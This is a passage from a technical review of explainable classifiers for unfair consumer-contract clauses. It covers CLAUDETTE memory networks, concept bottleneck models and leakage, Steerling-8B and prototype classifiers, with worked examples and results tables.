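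The drawback is that the network need not use the logic of a sentence. The 2021 network represents each sentence as the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order. "The provider may terminate without telling the user" and "The user may terminate without telling the provider" therefore have the same vector, although only the first describes a threat to consumers. Removing "not" from the 18-word reason about missing grounds would change its average only slightly. The network may still learn which clauses go with which reasons, but only from patterns in the vectors.

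### How a memory network uses the reasons

A memory network is a neural network that can consult a set of stored sentences, each in its own memory slot. Researchers developed such networks largely for question answering. For example, to work out where the milk is, a network needs both of the stored sentences "Joe travelled to the office" and "Joe left the milk". In clause classification, however, the clause itself usually contains enough information to predict the label. In their later study of transformers with memories, Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that the stored knowledge is not strictly required for the task.

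The network turns the clause into a vector q and each stored reason into a vector mᵢ. A small neural network compares the two and produces a similarity score s(q, mᵢ). The rest of the calculation is

wᵢ = σ(s(q, mᵢ)), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

c = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ

The sigmoid function σ turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1. The network adds up the weighted reasons to get a single vector c, concatenates c with q, and classifies the clause from the result.

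Suppose the memory holds three reasons and the input is the Academia.edu clause. The network gives the reason about missing grounds a score of 2, the one about missing notice a score of 0, and the one about dormant accounts a score of −2. Their weights are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. If the reasons' vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then

c = 0.88 × (1, 0) + 0.50 × (0, 1) + 0.12 × (1, 1) = (1.00, 0.62)

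If the clause's own vector is (0.3, 0.9), the output layers receive (0.3, 0.9, 1.00, 0.62). Real vectors are much longer (the 2021 network used 256 numbers per word), but the arithmetic is the same.

The earlier network of Lagioia and colleagues used softmax weights, which always add up to 1. For a harmless clause that matches none of the three reasons, all of the scores might be −2. Softmax would then give each reason a weight of 0.33. The sigmoid gives each 0.12, so the network can give all of its reasons low weights. It can also give several reasons high weights at once, which suits clauses like Box's.

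### Teaching the network which reason applies

With weak supervision, the network learns only from the labels "fair" and "unfair". It has access to all the reasons for a category, but the training data doesn't show which ones the lawyers chose for each clause. The network learns to give a reason more weight only if doing so helps predict the label.

With strong supervision, the training data also include the lawyers' choices, and the researchers add a second loss. For each pair of a right reason m₊ and a wrong reason m₋, the loss is

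L = max(0, γ − σ(s(q, m₊)) + σ(s(q, m₋)))

The margin γ is 0.5, so the loss for a pair falls to zero once the right reason's weight is at least 0.5 above the wrong one's. In the example, the lawyers chose missing grounds and missing notice. The weight for missing grounds is 0.76 above the weight for dormant accounts, so that pair has zero loss. The weight for missing notice is only 0.38 above the weight for dormant accounts, so that pair has a loss of 0.5 − 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.12. The average over the two pairs is 0.06. Training will tend to raise the weight for missing notice or lower the one for dormant accounts until the gap reaches 0.5.

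This loss applies to the weights that users will see, much like the loss that trains an attention head to match human highlights. It rewards the network for giving the lawyers' reasons high weights, but not for relying on those reasons when it predicts the label. It also gives no training signal on fair clauses, which have no correct reason.

### Whether the reasons improved detection

Lagioia and colleagues first tried the idea on liability clauses only, using weak supervision and 21 reasons. One expert had written five broad reasons and another 16 narrower ones. Their network read its memory six times for each clause, adding the result to the clause's vector each time. Its F1 score was 64.3 percent, compared with 63.7 for the SVM and 56.3 for the better of two neural networks without a memory.

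The memory network's advantage over the SVM is small and seems not very stable. Its average precision was 68.4 percent and its average recall 84.3 percent, so its F1 score would have been near 75.5 if it had done about equally well on all ten parts of the data. Its average F1 score was 64.3, so the balance between precision and recall probably varied a great deal from one part to another. The reason the network used most was a very general one about blanket phrases such as "to the fullest extent permissible by law".

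The 2021 study tested each of the five categories separately and counted potentially unfair and clearly unfair clauses together. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over ten test runs. CNN is a convolutional network, which did better in every category than the other neural network without a memory.

| Category | SVM | CNN | Memory, weak supervision | Memory, strong supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
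| Arbitration | 0.350 | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.526 |
| Unilateral changes | 0.673 | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Content removal | 0.538 | 0.584 | 0.596 | 0.606 |
| Limitation of liability | 0.636 | 0.627 | 0.649 | 0.659 |
| Unilateral termination | 0.636 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.666 |

The gain was by far the largest for arbitration clauses, and Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that added knowledge helps most where examples are scarce. But scarcity also makes the result noisy. There are 106 unfair arbitration clauses and only about 11 in each test run, so missing one more or one fewer changes recall by nine percentage points. Unilateral changes did not improve, and the gains in the other three categories were between 0.02 and 0.03 over the better of the SVM and the CNN.

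The lawyers' reasons may also have contributed little to the improvement. In the termination category, the weakly supervised network never selected a reason from its memory for an unfair clause, yet its F1 score was 0.664 against the SVM's 0.636. The strongly supervised network selected a reason for 99.8 percent of these clauses and scored 0.666, just 0.002 more than the weakly supervised one. The gain over the SVM must have come mostly from something else, such as the way the neural network represents words.

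Weights too small to count as use may still have had some effect. But even for arbitration, most of the improvement appeared under weak supervision, when the network used its memory for only 29 percent of the unfair clauses. A simple control would be to retrain the network with unrelated sentences in its memory and see how much of the improvement remains. The published comparisons include networks without a memory, but not this control.

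### How often the network chose the right reason

Strong supervision was meant to improve the choice of reasons, and the researchers compared the results with a trivial rule that always names the most common reason in the category. Their figures are not directly comparable, because they score the network's top-ranked reason only on clauses where the network used its memory, but score the trivial rule on all unfair clauses. The fourth column of this table multiplies the two columns before it to make the strongly supervised network's results comparable with the rule's. All figures are percentages.

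| Category | Memory used | Top reason right, where memory used | Top reason right, all unfair clauses | Commonest reason right, all unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 54.7 | 74.1 | 40.6 | 69.8 |
| Unilateral changes | 87.2 | 85.0 | 74.1 | 83.7 |
| Content removal | 14.8 | 37.5 | 5.6 | 54.6 |
| Limitation of liability | 17.4 | 32.1 | 5.6 | 67.6 |
| Unilateral termination | 99.8 | 38.7 | 38.6 | 38.8 |

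The network does not beat the trivial rule in any category when all unfair clauses are counted. This comparison is a little harsh because it treats giving no reason the same as giving a wrong one, which is worse. When the network did use its memory, its top choice was right slightly more often than the rule for arbitration and unilateral changes. But the rule might also do better on those clauses than it does overall, if the network tends to use its memory when the most common reason applies.

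Termination may be especially difficult because all 28 reasons mention it, so the word does not help to choose between them. The Academia.edu clause also contains no words about grounds that could match the complaint that grounds are missing.

Ruggeri and colleagues also count a choice as correct if any of the selected reasons is right. By that measure, strong supervision reached 91 percent for arbitration and 84 percent for liability, again counting only cases where the network used its memory. But the network selected about four of the eight arbitration reasons on average, and between ten and eleven of the 18 for liability. With lists that long, at least one reason is likely to be right. (The article says the network never selects more than half of the memory on average, but its table gives 58.6 percent for liability.) Weak supervision reached 97 percent for arbitration, but it selected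 nearly seven of the eight reasons.

Strong supervision made the network more selective in several categories. For one clause about changes to a service, the strongly supervised network selected only the right reason, while the weakly supervised one selected every reason in the category. For termination clauses, however, Ruggeri and colleagues found that strong supervision affected the training too much and made the network overuse its memory. Their statistics cover only unfair clauses, so they do not show how often the network also selects reasons for fair ones. If it does so just as often, users cannot tell from a selected reason whether a clause is unfair.

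*Explaining potentially unfair clauses to the consumer with the CLAUDETTE tool* (Liepiņa, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2020) describes a website that makes these lists available to the public. Anyone can paste in a contract, and the site marks the unfair sentences, names the category, and lists the reasons that the network used, each with a "confidence score" between 0 and 1. For example, experts had linked three reasons to a termination clause from Goodreads, a book-review site: the company could close accounts for any reason, without notice, or because it alone had decided that a user had broken the rules.

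If the score next to a reason is the memory weight, as the description of the method suggests, it reflects how well the network matched the sentence with the clause. A consumer who sees a score of 0.88 may wrongly think that the reason has an 88 percent chance of being correct, or that it accounts for 88 percent of the decision.

### Adding a memory to BERT

Averaging word vectors is a crude way to represent a legal argument, so Ruggeri and colleagues replaced it with a transformer in 2021. Their model, memBERT, encodes both the clause and the stored reasons with the same copy of BERT, and the remaining steps are much as before. They also built memDistilBERT, which uses DistilBERT instead. To see how the models perform with little data, they trained and tested them on 30 of the 100 contracts.

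The table compares DistilBERT with memDistilBERT. Mean reciprocal rank measures how well a model chooses reasons. A clause scores 1 if the highest-ranked correct reason is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on. The metric is the average of these scores.

| Category | F1, no memory | F1, memory with strong supervision | Mean reciprocal rank, weak supervision | Mean reciprocal rank, strong supervision |
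|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.447 | 0.504 | 0.478 | 0.864 |
| Unilateral changes | 0.635 | 0.609 | 0.522 | 0.886 |
| Content removal | 0.620 | 0.670 | 0.478 | 0.681 |
| Limitation of liability | 0.670 | 0.686 | 0.328 | 0.474 |
| Unilateral termination | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.193 | 0.567 |

With the memory, F1 scores rise in three categories and fall in two, but Ruggeri and colleagues report that these differences are not statistically significant. Strong supervision improves the ranking of reasons in all five categories, and the improvement is significant in all but content removal.

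That is the best evidence that a network can learn to match clauses with lawyers' reasons, but it doesn't mean that the top-ranked reason is usually right. With strong supervision, memDistilBERT's first choice was right for 73 percent of unfair arbitration clauses, 81 percent of changes, 43 percent of content removals, 44 percent of terminations and 22 percent of liability clauses. In the full collection, always choosing the most common reason would have been right for 70, 84, 55, 39 and 68 percent. The proportions may differ in the 30 contracts, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap for liability clauses. For a liability clause with four right reasons, picking one of the 18 possible reasons at random would also be right 22 percent of the time.

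The examples in the study also suggest that a network may not need the reason it displays. DistilBERT failed to detect the clause "You agree to resolve all disputes with us through arbitration" as unfair, but both versions of memDistilBERT labelled it correctly. The strongly supervised version selected exactly the right reason. Its correct label doesn't prove that it needed that reason, however, because the weakly supervised version reached the same label while hardly using its memory. The two are separate networks, so the strongly supervised one may still have needed the reason.

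### Working with only part of the memory

Encoding every stored sentence with a transformer takes a lot of computer memory. This was manageable for 28 termination reasons but not for hundreds of sentences, so Ruggeri and colleagues also tested models that use only a small sample of the stored sentences at a time. For contracts, the sample had five reasons.

The simplest strategy draws the sample at random. The other two give each reason i a priority

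pᵢ = (importanceᵢ + ε)^α

where ε is a small number that keeps the priority above zero, and α controls how strongly the sampling favours important reasons. With α at 0, all reasons are equally likely. One strategy uses the average weight that a reason receives on the unfair clauses in a batch of training examples as its importance. The other multiplies each weight by

exp(loss without the memory − loss with the memory)

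before averaging. For example, if the memory lowers the loss on a clause from 0.9 to 0.4, the factor is exp(0.5), or 1.65, and a weight of 0.8 becomes 1.32. If the memory raises the loss from 0.4 to 0.9, the factor is 0.61 and the same weight becomes 0.49. This strategy considers whether the memory helped with the label, not just whether a reason resembled the clause. However, the comparison is for the whole sample of reasons, so a useless reason can benefit from being drawn together with a useful one.

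Sampling made little difference to detection. With weak supervision, memBERT's F1 score for termination was 0.723 both with all 28 reasons and with five random ones. In the other categories, sampling raised the score three times and lowered it once. If the network depended on finding the reason that applied to a clause, withholding most of the reasons should have lowered its scores. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers trained a separate network for each setting, and a network trained on samples may learn to rely less on its memory.

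Sampling is a more serious problem for explanations because it continues after training. If the software draws five of the 28 termination reasons at random, a clause's only right reason will be missing 82 percent of the time, and the network cannot then give it as the explanation. Sampling by priority favours reasons that were important for many clauses, so a rare reason may be even less likely to be available for the clauses it applies to. The priorities are the same for every clause, but Ruggeri and colleagues hope to choose the sample to fit each input.

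### When the right reason is missing

The same study included a second task in which the memory sometimes had no suitable sentence. The classifier had to decide whether sentences from Wikipedia contained a claim, such as that God exists. Its memory held between 130 and 642 sentences of evidence from the same articles, depending on the number of topics, and the transformer-based models processed ten at a time. Each piece of evidence supported at most five claims, so the networks had few examples for learning which evidence supported which claims.

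On the largest version of the task, with four topics, DistilBERT had an F1 score of 0.451 without a memory, and the best memDistilBERT scored 0.453. With one topic, the scores were 0.317 and 0.354. Priority sampling was almost the same as random sampling because hardly any piece of evidence was useful for many claims.

memBERT sometimes selected evidence that contradicted the claim. For example, one sentence reported the argument that all human experience proves the existence of God. The dataset links no evidence to this claim, but memBERT classified it correctly and selected evidence anyway. With strong supervision, its first choice was a sentence in which three prominent atheists assert that holy books are human inventions. From this and other examples, Ruggeri and colleagues suspect that memBERT relies on words that express an opinion, such as "suggests" and "asserts". Such words help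 identify claims, and the evidence may have matched because it contained one of them.

A contract classifier could fail in the same way when a company invents a new kind of unfair term. Suppose a website reserved the right to close the account of anyone who also used a competitor's service. None of the 28 termination reasons mentions competitors. The sigmoid allows the network to give every reason a low weight, which would be correct here. But with strong supervision, memBERT gave at least one reason a high weight for every unfair clause in all five categories, so it would probably do the same here and show the user a fluent legal sentence about a different problem.

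An engineer could measure how often this happens by removing a clause's right reasons from the memory and running the network again. Ideally, the network would then select nothing. If it selects the next most similar sentence instead, it needs a safeguard, such as a minimum weight that the engineer has tested on clauses with no right reason. Neither CLAUDETTE study reports such a test.

### Testing whether a reason affects the label

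The weights these networks display do not show whether a reason influenced a decision, because the clause's own vector also reaches the output. In the worked example, suppose the output layer multiplies the four numbers (0.3, 0.9, 1.00, 0.62) by 0, 4, 0.5 and 0.5 and adds the results to get the gap between the logits. The gap is 4.41, which gives "unfair" a probability of 98.8 percent. Removing the reason about missing grounds, which had a weight of 0.88, changes c from (1.00, 0.62) to (0.12, 0.62). The gap falls to 3.97, but the probability is still 98.1 percent.

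Now suppose the output layer ignores the clause's vector and uses only the third number, multiplied by 4.41. The probability is again 98.8 percent and the weights are unchanged, but deleting the same reason lowers the probability to 63 percent. A consumer sees the same sentence with the same score in both cases. The engineer can tell the cases apart by deleting the reason and running the network once more.

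Deleting the reason could also lower the probability just because the network was trained with a full memory. Replacing the reason with a sentence on another topic, such as dormant accounts, would keep the number of stored sentences the same. If the label depends on the reason's meaning, replacing the reason should have a larger effect than paraphrasing it. The engineer could also add grounds for termination to the clause and check that this lowers both the weight of the reason about missing grounds and the probability of "unfair".

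La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021), in *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, ran tests of this kind on another type of memory network, which stores parts of the input in its memory as it reads instead of using expert-written reasons. The task was to choose between two endings for a story with four opening sentences. The researchers ranked the four sentences by how often the network read them back from memory, then gave the network only one of them and checked whether it chose the same ending as before.

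It did so for 63.8 percent of the test stories with the most-read sentence, compared with 55.6 percent with a random sentence and 53.6 percent with the least-read one. Guessing between the two endings would give 50 percent, so the ranking contains only a little information about what the network used. In one story, the researchers changed a sentence about a couple who meet in person to say that they never met. The network's confidence in the happy ending fell from 89 to 61 percent.

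Nobody has published comparable results for the CLAUDETTE networks, although their loss-based sampling strategy already compares the output with and without the memory. Comparing the output with and without each displayed reason in the same way would measure how much that reason affects the label.

The benefit to users is just as uncertain. Ruggeri and colleagues mention a first qualitative evaluation with domain experts but present only two example clauses. In the memBERT study, they say that measuring interpretability directly would require studies with people, which they do not have. Such studies should include wrong reasons as well as right ones. A lawyer's sentence under a wrongly flagged clause might help a consumer see the mistake, or it might make the mistake more convincing, as did the arguments that Bansal and colleagues wrote for wrong answers to law school questions.

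### Later work on the contracts

Since 2022, research with these contracts has focused more on detecting unfair clauses than on explaining them. *AI in search of unfairness* (2022) used the five categories to compare contract terms in different digital markets. In the talk *LLMs for Unfairness Detection in Consumer Contracts*, Lippi (2024) listed two new uses for the lawyers' reasons as future work: putting them in a language model's instructions, or having software retrieve the relevant ones for each clause.

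In the group's next comparison, *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection*, Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models with up to 32 billion parameters on the project's existing collection of 142 contracts, labelled with nine categories. The prompts defined each category, and the published templates for judging one category at a time asked for a "yes" or "no" without an explanation. The best fine-tuned BERT-family model had a macro F1 score of 77.9 percent, while the best language model reached 72 percent. Much stronger language models have since appeared, so the gap may no longer exist.

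*Text to Trust* (2025) also compares fine-tuned and prompted models on CLAUDETTE's clauses. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) turns the categories into a written policy for a language model.

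## Classifiers that decide through concepts, prototypes or stored cases

The CLAUDETTE networks could reach a label without using the lawyers' reasons because the clause's vector also went to the output. A concept bottleneck model removes that route by scoring the text on a list of named concepts and computing the label from those scores alone. Other classifiers decide by comparing the text with stored examples. In both designs, the displayed reason is part of the calculation, but a concept score may not measure the concept it is named after, and similarity to a stored example may not justify the label.

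### From concepts to a label

Suppose a contract classifier has two concepts, "the company can terminate without notice" and "the clause states grounds for termination". A neural network reads the Academia.edu clause and gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.2, each meant as the probability that the concept applies. The output layer has a weight of 2 for the missing notice and −1 for the stated grounds:

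score = 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.6

The sigmoid function turns 1.6 into an 83 percent probability that the clause is unfair.

This calculation can include the lawyers' complaint about missing grounds, which highlighting can't. If the clause stated grounds, the score for grounds would be close to 1 and the total would be only 0.8, so their absence adds 0.8.

A person can also correct a concept's value, which researchers call an intervention. If a lawyer notices that the contract promises 30 days' notice elsewhere and changes the value from 0.9 to 0, the total falls to −0.2. The probability of "unfair" drops to 45 percent and the label changes to "fair". This doesn't work with attributions, because changing a SHAP score has no effect on the classifier.

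Training such a model takes concept labels as well as the final labels, and two losses. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways of using them. Joint training minimises both at once:

L = λ · L(concepts) + L(label)

L(concepts) penalises wrong concept scores, L(label) penalises wrong labels, and λ sets the weight of L(concepts). If λ is 0, training does not use the concept labels and the result is an ordinary classifier. In sequential training, developers train the concept network first and then train the output layer on its predicted scores. In independent training, they train the output layer on the true concept labels instead.

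The part of the model that processes the text is still a deep network, however developers train it. Users can see why scores of 0.9 and 0.2 lead to the label "unfair", but not why the clause got a 0.9.

### Concept bottlenecks for text

Most research on concept bottlenecks uses images. Text datasets rarely come with concept labels, so researchers have used language models to supply them. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses simple adjectives as concepts for recognising hate speech and responses to it, on the grounds that language models can score adjectives well and people can easily check them.

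In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built text classifiers for datasets with up to 560,000 training examples. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each label and collected 208 to 476 per dataset. A model that turns sentences into vectors then scored how similar each training text was to each concept. Sun and colleagues set a score to zero if it was negative or if the concept belonged to a different label from the text's. They trained RoBERTa with an added concept layer to reproduce these corrected scores. They then trained a linear output layer with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, so that each label depends on fewer concepts.

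The table shows accuracy in percent, with and without the correction.

| Dataset | Concepts, uncorrected | Concepts, corrected | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of phrases) | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| AG News (topics) | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

With the correction, the concept model is at most 0.6 points behind the ordinary classifier, and slightly ahead on two datasets. But the correction uses the true label to set the concept scores. If a negative review praises the food, its training target for "amazing flavors" is zero, because ChatGPT proposed that concept for positive reviews. Training therefore pushes the concept towards meaning "a positive review that mentions flavour". The shift is incomplete, since the concept was still active in one review that the classifier labelled negative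 because of the prices.

Sun and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate how well each concept's name fit the texts where the concept scored highest. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for their version of two earlier text bottlenecks. They call this a test of faithfulness, but it covers only the highest-scoring texts, so a concept could fit its name there and respond to something else in other texts.

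Their most informative experiment removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier, since people disagree about what counts as expensive. This changed the labels of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. Removing a concept is a cleaner intervention than deleting words, because the text stays intact and the effect follows directly from the output weights. Another language model classified 2,162 of those reviews (79 percent) as complaining about prices. In the other 564, either that model missed the complaint or the "overpriced" score also reflected other kinds of dissatisfaction.

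### Concept leakage

If the "overpriced" score did reflect general dissatisfaction, that would be concept leakage, in which information about the label reaches the output through a concept score even though it isn't part of the concept's meaning. Joint training encourages leakage because extra information in the concept scores can reduce the loss on the labels.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also erases the information about spread, so the recommendation can change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

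To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare how much a predicted concept score ĉ and the true concept c each reveal about the label y:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the label, and the mutual information I is how much knowing the concept reduces it.

Suppose half of the clauses in a dataset are unfair, and the concept "states no grounds" applies to three quarters of the unfair clauses and one quarter of the fair ones. Knowing whether the concept applies removes 19 percent of the uncertainty about the label. Suppose also that when the concept applies, the network scores it 0.9 in unfair clauses and 0.8 in fair ones, and when it doesn't apply, 0.2 in unfair clauses and 0.1 in fair ones. Rounded to yes or no, every concept score is correct. But the exact scores reveal the label completely, so the leakage is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. Even a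 linear output layer could use these small differences by subtracting the score of a closely related concept.

The difference between 0.9 and 0.8 reflects only whether the network has already classified the clause as unfair, but a lawyer would read the 0.9 as near certainty that the clause states no grounds. The explanation still calculates the concept's contribution to the label correctly, as exactly its weight times its score, but gives the concept the wrong name. Madsen and colleagues make the same distinction with a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender.

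Good accuracy does not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on synthetic tabular data, each of which predicted about 99 percent of both concepts and labels correctly. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model stayed as accurate as an output layer trained on true concepts, but the other fell 30 percentage points below that level. Across eight tabular and image datasets, the correlation between their leakage measure and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

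Other measures define leakage slightly differently. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Any improvement from adding the predicted scores counts as leakage. If the score for missing notice also reflected missing grounds, this measure would not count that as leakage as long as grounds were on the list of concepts, whereas Parisini and colleagues' measure could. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts.

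*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler check, retraining the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training examples. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the inputs, so a model that relies on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance. The published test used images, but an engineer could run it on a contract classifier by changing only the training data.

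*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly image models can fail this sort of check. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", or with terms from Roman law, and still got more than 85 percent accuracy on photographs from 100 categories. These models computed the concepts with one linear layer and the label with another. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the concepts in between need not restrict the result. Tapli and colleagues fix this by adding a nonlinear step to the part that computes the concepts. Sun and colleagues' text model sets negative concept scores to zero before the output layer, which keeps the two layers from being equivalent to one but doesn't prevent leakage in general.

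Giving the concept loss more weight reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that some remains. They eliminated it by training the two parts independently and rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1. Rounding alone may not be enough, since Makonnen and colleagues cite evidence that some leakage can remain afterwards.

### Whether leakage is always harmful

Preventing leakage can reduce accuracy a lot if the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that incomplete lists are normal and that some leakage is therefore necessary. He calls leakage benign if the representation keeps the information about the label that the named concepts lack, and if the information about each named concept stays in the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting that concept.

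His evidence comes from photographs of birds. A strict model with 22 concepts identified the species 47.6 percent of the time. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3 percent and recognised the concepts about as well. An additional loss penalised the hybrid for wrong labels when the true concept scores replaced all of its own. With this loss, it became more accurate as people supplied more correct concepts.

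The hybrid model also seemed to use the named concepts in much the same way as the strict one. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest output weights for each species, and the two models shared 4.3 of them on average. Two training runs of the strict model shared 4.5. Without the additional loss, the hybrid shared only 2.0. He concludes that people who call the strict model interpretable have no good reason to deny the term to the hybrid, which explains its decisions at least in part.

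The argument is convincing about accuracy but less so about explanations. A user can learn little from the five largest weights about the combined effect of 500 unnamed inputs, each of which may have a small weight. The 26-point gain in accuracy must come largely from those inputs, since the two models have the same named concepts. The named concepts are therefore probably not enough to explain the answer for many of the birds that only the hybrid gets right, and a user cannot tell which birds those are.

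A later paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), weakens his case. It proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when one of his conditions holds exactly and the other almost exactly. The output layer may have learned to combine the concept scores, including their typical errors, with the unnamed numbers. Correcting a score while leaving the unnamed numbers unchanged can then produce a combination from which the output layer predicts poorly.

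People also rarely correct every concept. On the bird photographs, Verghese and colleagues corrected 50 concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, the average error ended lower than it started, but in 91.2 percent of the orders it rose above its starting level along the way. A further loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this share to 51.4 percent with almost no change in accuracy. The increases were mostly small, and the further loss shrank the largest by 93 percent on average.

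Neither paper tested text, but contracts share the cause of the trouble, because companies can always invent an unfair term that isn't on the lawyers' list. A consumer group that only wants a list of suspicious clauses might reasonably accept a classifier with unnamed inputs. If it also wants to show consumers the reasons for each decision, it needs to know how much of the decision did not depend on those reasons.

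### A language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues trained, reports this amount for every output. It is a general language model with 8 billion parameters, not a classifier, and its developer, Guide Labs, sells interpretable models. Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal vector into three parts, so the score of each possible next word is an exact sum:

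score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named part is itself a sum with one term per concept. Each term is the concept's activation, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a fixed number that measures how strongly the concept favours the word.

Software produced the names by extracting hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merging them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. The model also learned about three times as many unnamed concepts. The remainder is whatever the named and unnamed concepts don't account for.

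Someone could use the model as a classifier by asking it whether a clause is fair and comparing the scores of the words "unfair" and "fair". Suppose the gap between the scores is 4.4, of which 1.1 comes from named concepts, 2.9 from unnamed ones and 0.4 from the remainder. These parts add up exactly to the gap, but the named concepts account for only a quarter of it.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6 percent of the scores on average. This figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of the scores a person could understand. In the example, the same calculation would give 91 percent. Forcing the remainder to zero would raise the figure to 100 percent, but Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because removing it greatly reduced performance in a trial with a smaller model.

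The names are also only approximately right. A language model rated how well each concept's name fitted the words most strongly associated with the concept, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the annotated ones during training, always at first and later about half the time.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of those of open models of similar size that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. In smaller models, adding the concept layer had only a modest effect on how performance improved with computation. This is good evidence that a concept layer need not severely harm a language model's performance, though the comparison does not include the much larger leading models. An exact sum also does not guarantee control. A late version from the main training run did not respond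 reliably when the researchers turned concepts up or down, which they attributed to never having done so during training.

Steerling-8B can also show training texts that resemble an output. Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity, not causation. The software looks up the texts after the model produces the output, so they are a post-hoc explanation. Some classifiers instead base their decisions on such a comparison.

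### Prototypes and nearest neighbours

The simplest of these is the nearest-neighbour classifier. It stores the vectors of labelled texts, which can come from BERT, and gives a new text the label of the one whose vector is closest. It can also take the majority label of the five closest texts. For example, a new clause whose five closest neighbours are four unfair clauses and one fair one would be labelled "unfair" with 80 percent of the votes. Only those five clauses count in the vote, and anyone can check the effect of one by deleting it and letting the sixth closest take its place.

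A prototype classifier replaces the full collection with a small set of typical cases that it learns in training. ProSeNet, a 2019 design for text and other sequences, turns the distance d between the input's vector and each prototype into a similarity, exp(−d²), and feeds the similarities into a linear output layer. Suppose one prototype is an unfair clause that lets a company close accounts at any time, with a weight of 4, and another is a fair clause that promises 30 days' notice, with a weight of −3. If the squared distances are 0.2 and 1.6, the similarities are 0.82 and 0.20, and the score is

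4 × 0.82 − 3 × 0.20 = 2.68

This gives a 94 percent probability of "unfair". Each prototype starts out as a list of numbers, so ProSeNet replaces it with the vector of the nearest training text and can then display that text.

ProtoTEx, a 2022 model tested on propaganda in news articles, uses abstract vectors as prototypes and shows users the training examples closest to them as approximations of what the model used. Its designers paid special attention to labels defined by the absence of something, such as text without propaganda. A contract classifier could similarly learn a prototype for termination clauses that state no grounds.

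Pointing to a similar clause doesn't justify a decision unless the explanation includes how the two clauses are similar. The Academia.edu and DeviantArt clauses both let the website close accounts, but only DeviantArt's states a ground for doing so, which is the difference that mattered to the lawyers. The distance between two 768-number vectors combines topic, wording, length and everything else BERT encodes into one figure. A lawyer who cites an earlier case, by contrast, is expected to say which facts the two cases share and why those facts matter.

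Fine-tuning makes this worse because it tends to move texts with the same label closer together, so that the output layer can separate the classes. Two clauses may then be neighbours mainly because the network classifies both as unfair, and showing the stored case would repeat the decision instead of giving a reason for it.

Lucaci (2020), in *Interpretability for Deep Learning Text Classifiers*, explains decisions about film reviews with phrases from the training texts instead of whole reviews. A second network picks a phrase for each review, and the software measures how much adding the phrase changes the classifier's confidence. Using a phrase makes it clearer what the two texts have in common, but this is again a post-hoc explanation, and the phrase may not be what the classifier relied on in the original review.

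An engineer can find out which similarities affect the distance by editing the new text. If the Academia.edu clause keeps the same neighbours after the engineer adds grounds for termination, the distance probably reflects something else, such as the subject of closing accounts. A developer could also attach the lawyers' reasons to the stored clauses and display them with each match, but a reason applies to the new clause only if that clause resembles the stored one in the respect the reason mentions.

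## Language models that classify from a written policy and state their reasons

A large language model can apply the lawyers' standard to the Academia.edu clause without comparing the clause with stored cases. It takes a written policy and the text to classify, and produces reasoning followed by a label. The reasoning can mention the grounds that are missing from the clause, which highlighting cannot show. But a language model can write a good argument for a label even if the argument played no part in producing that label.

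### From a policy to a label

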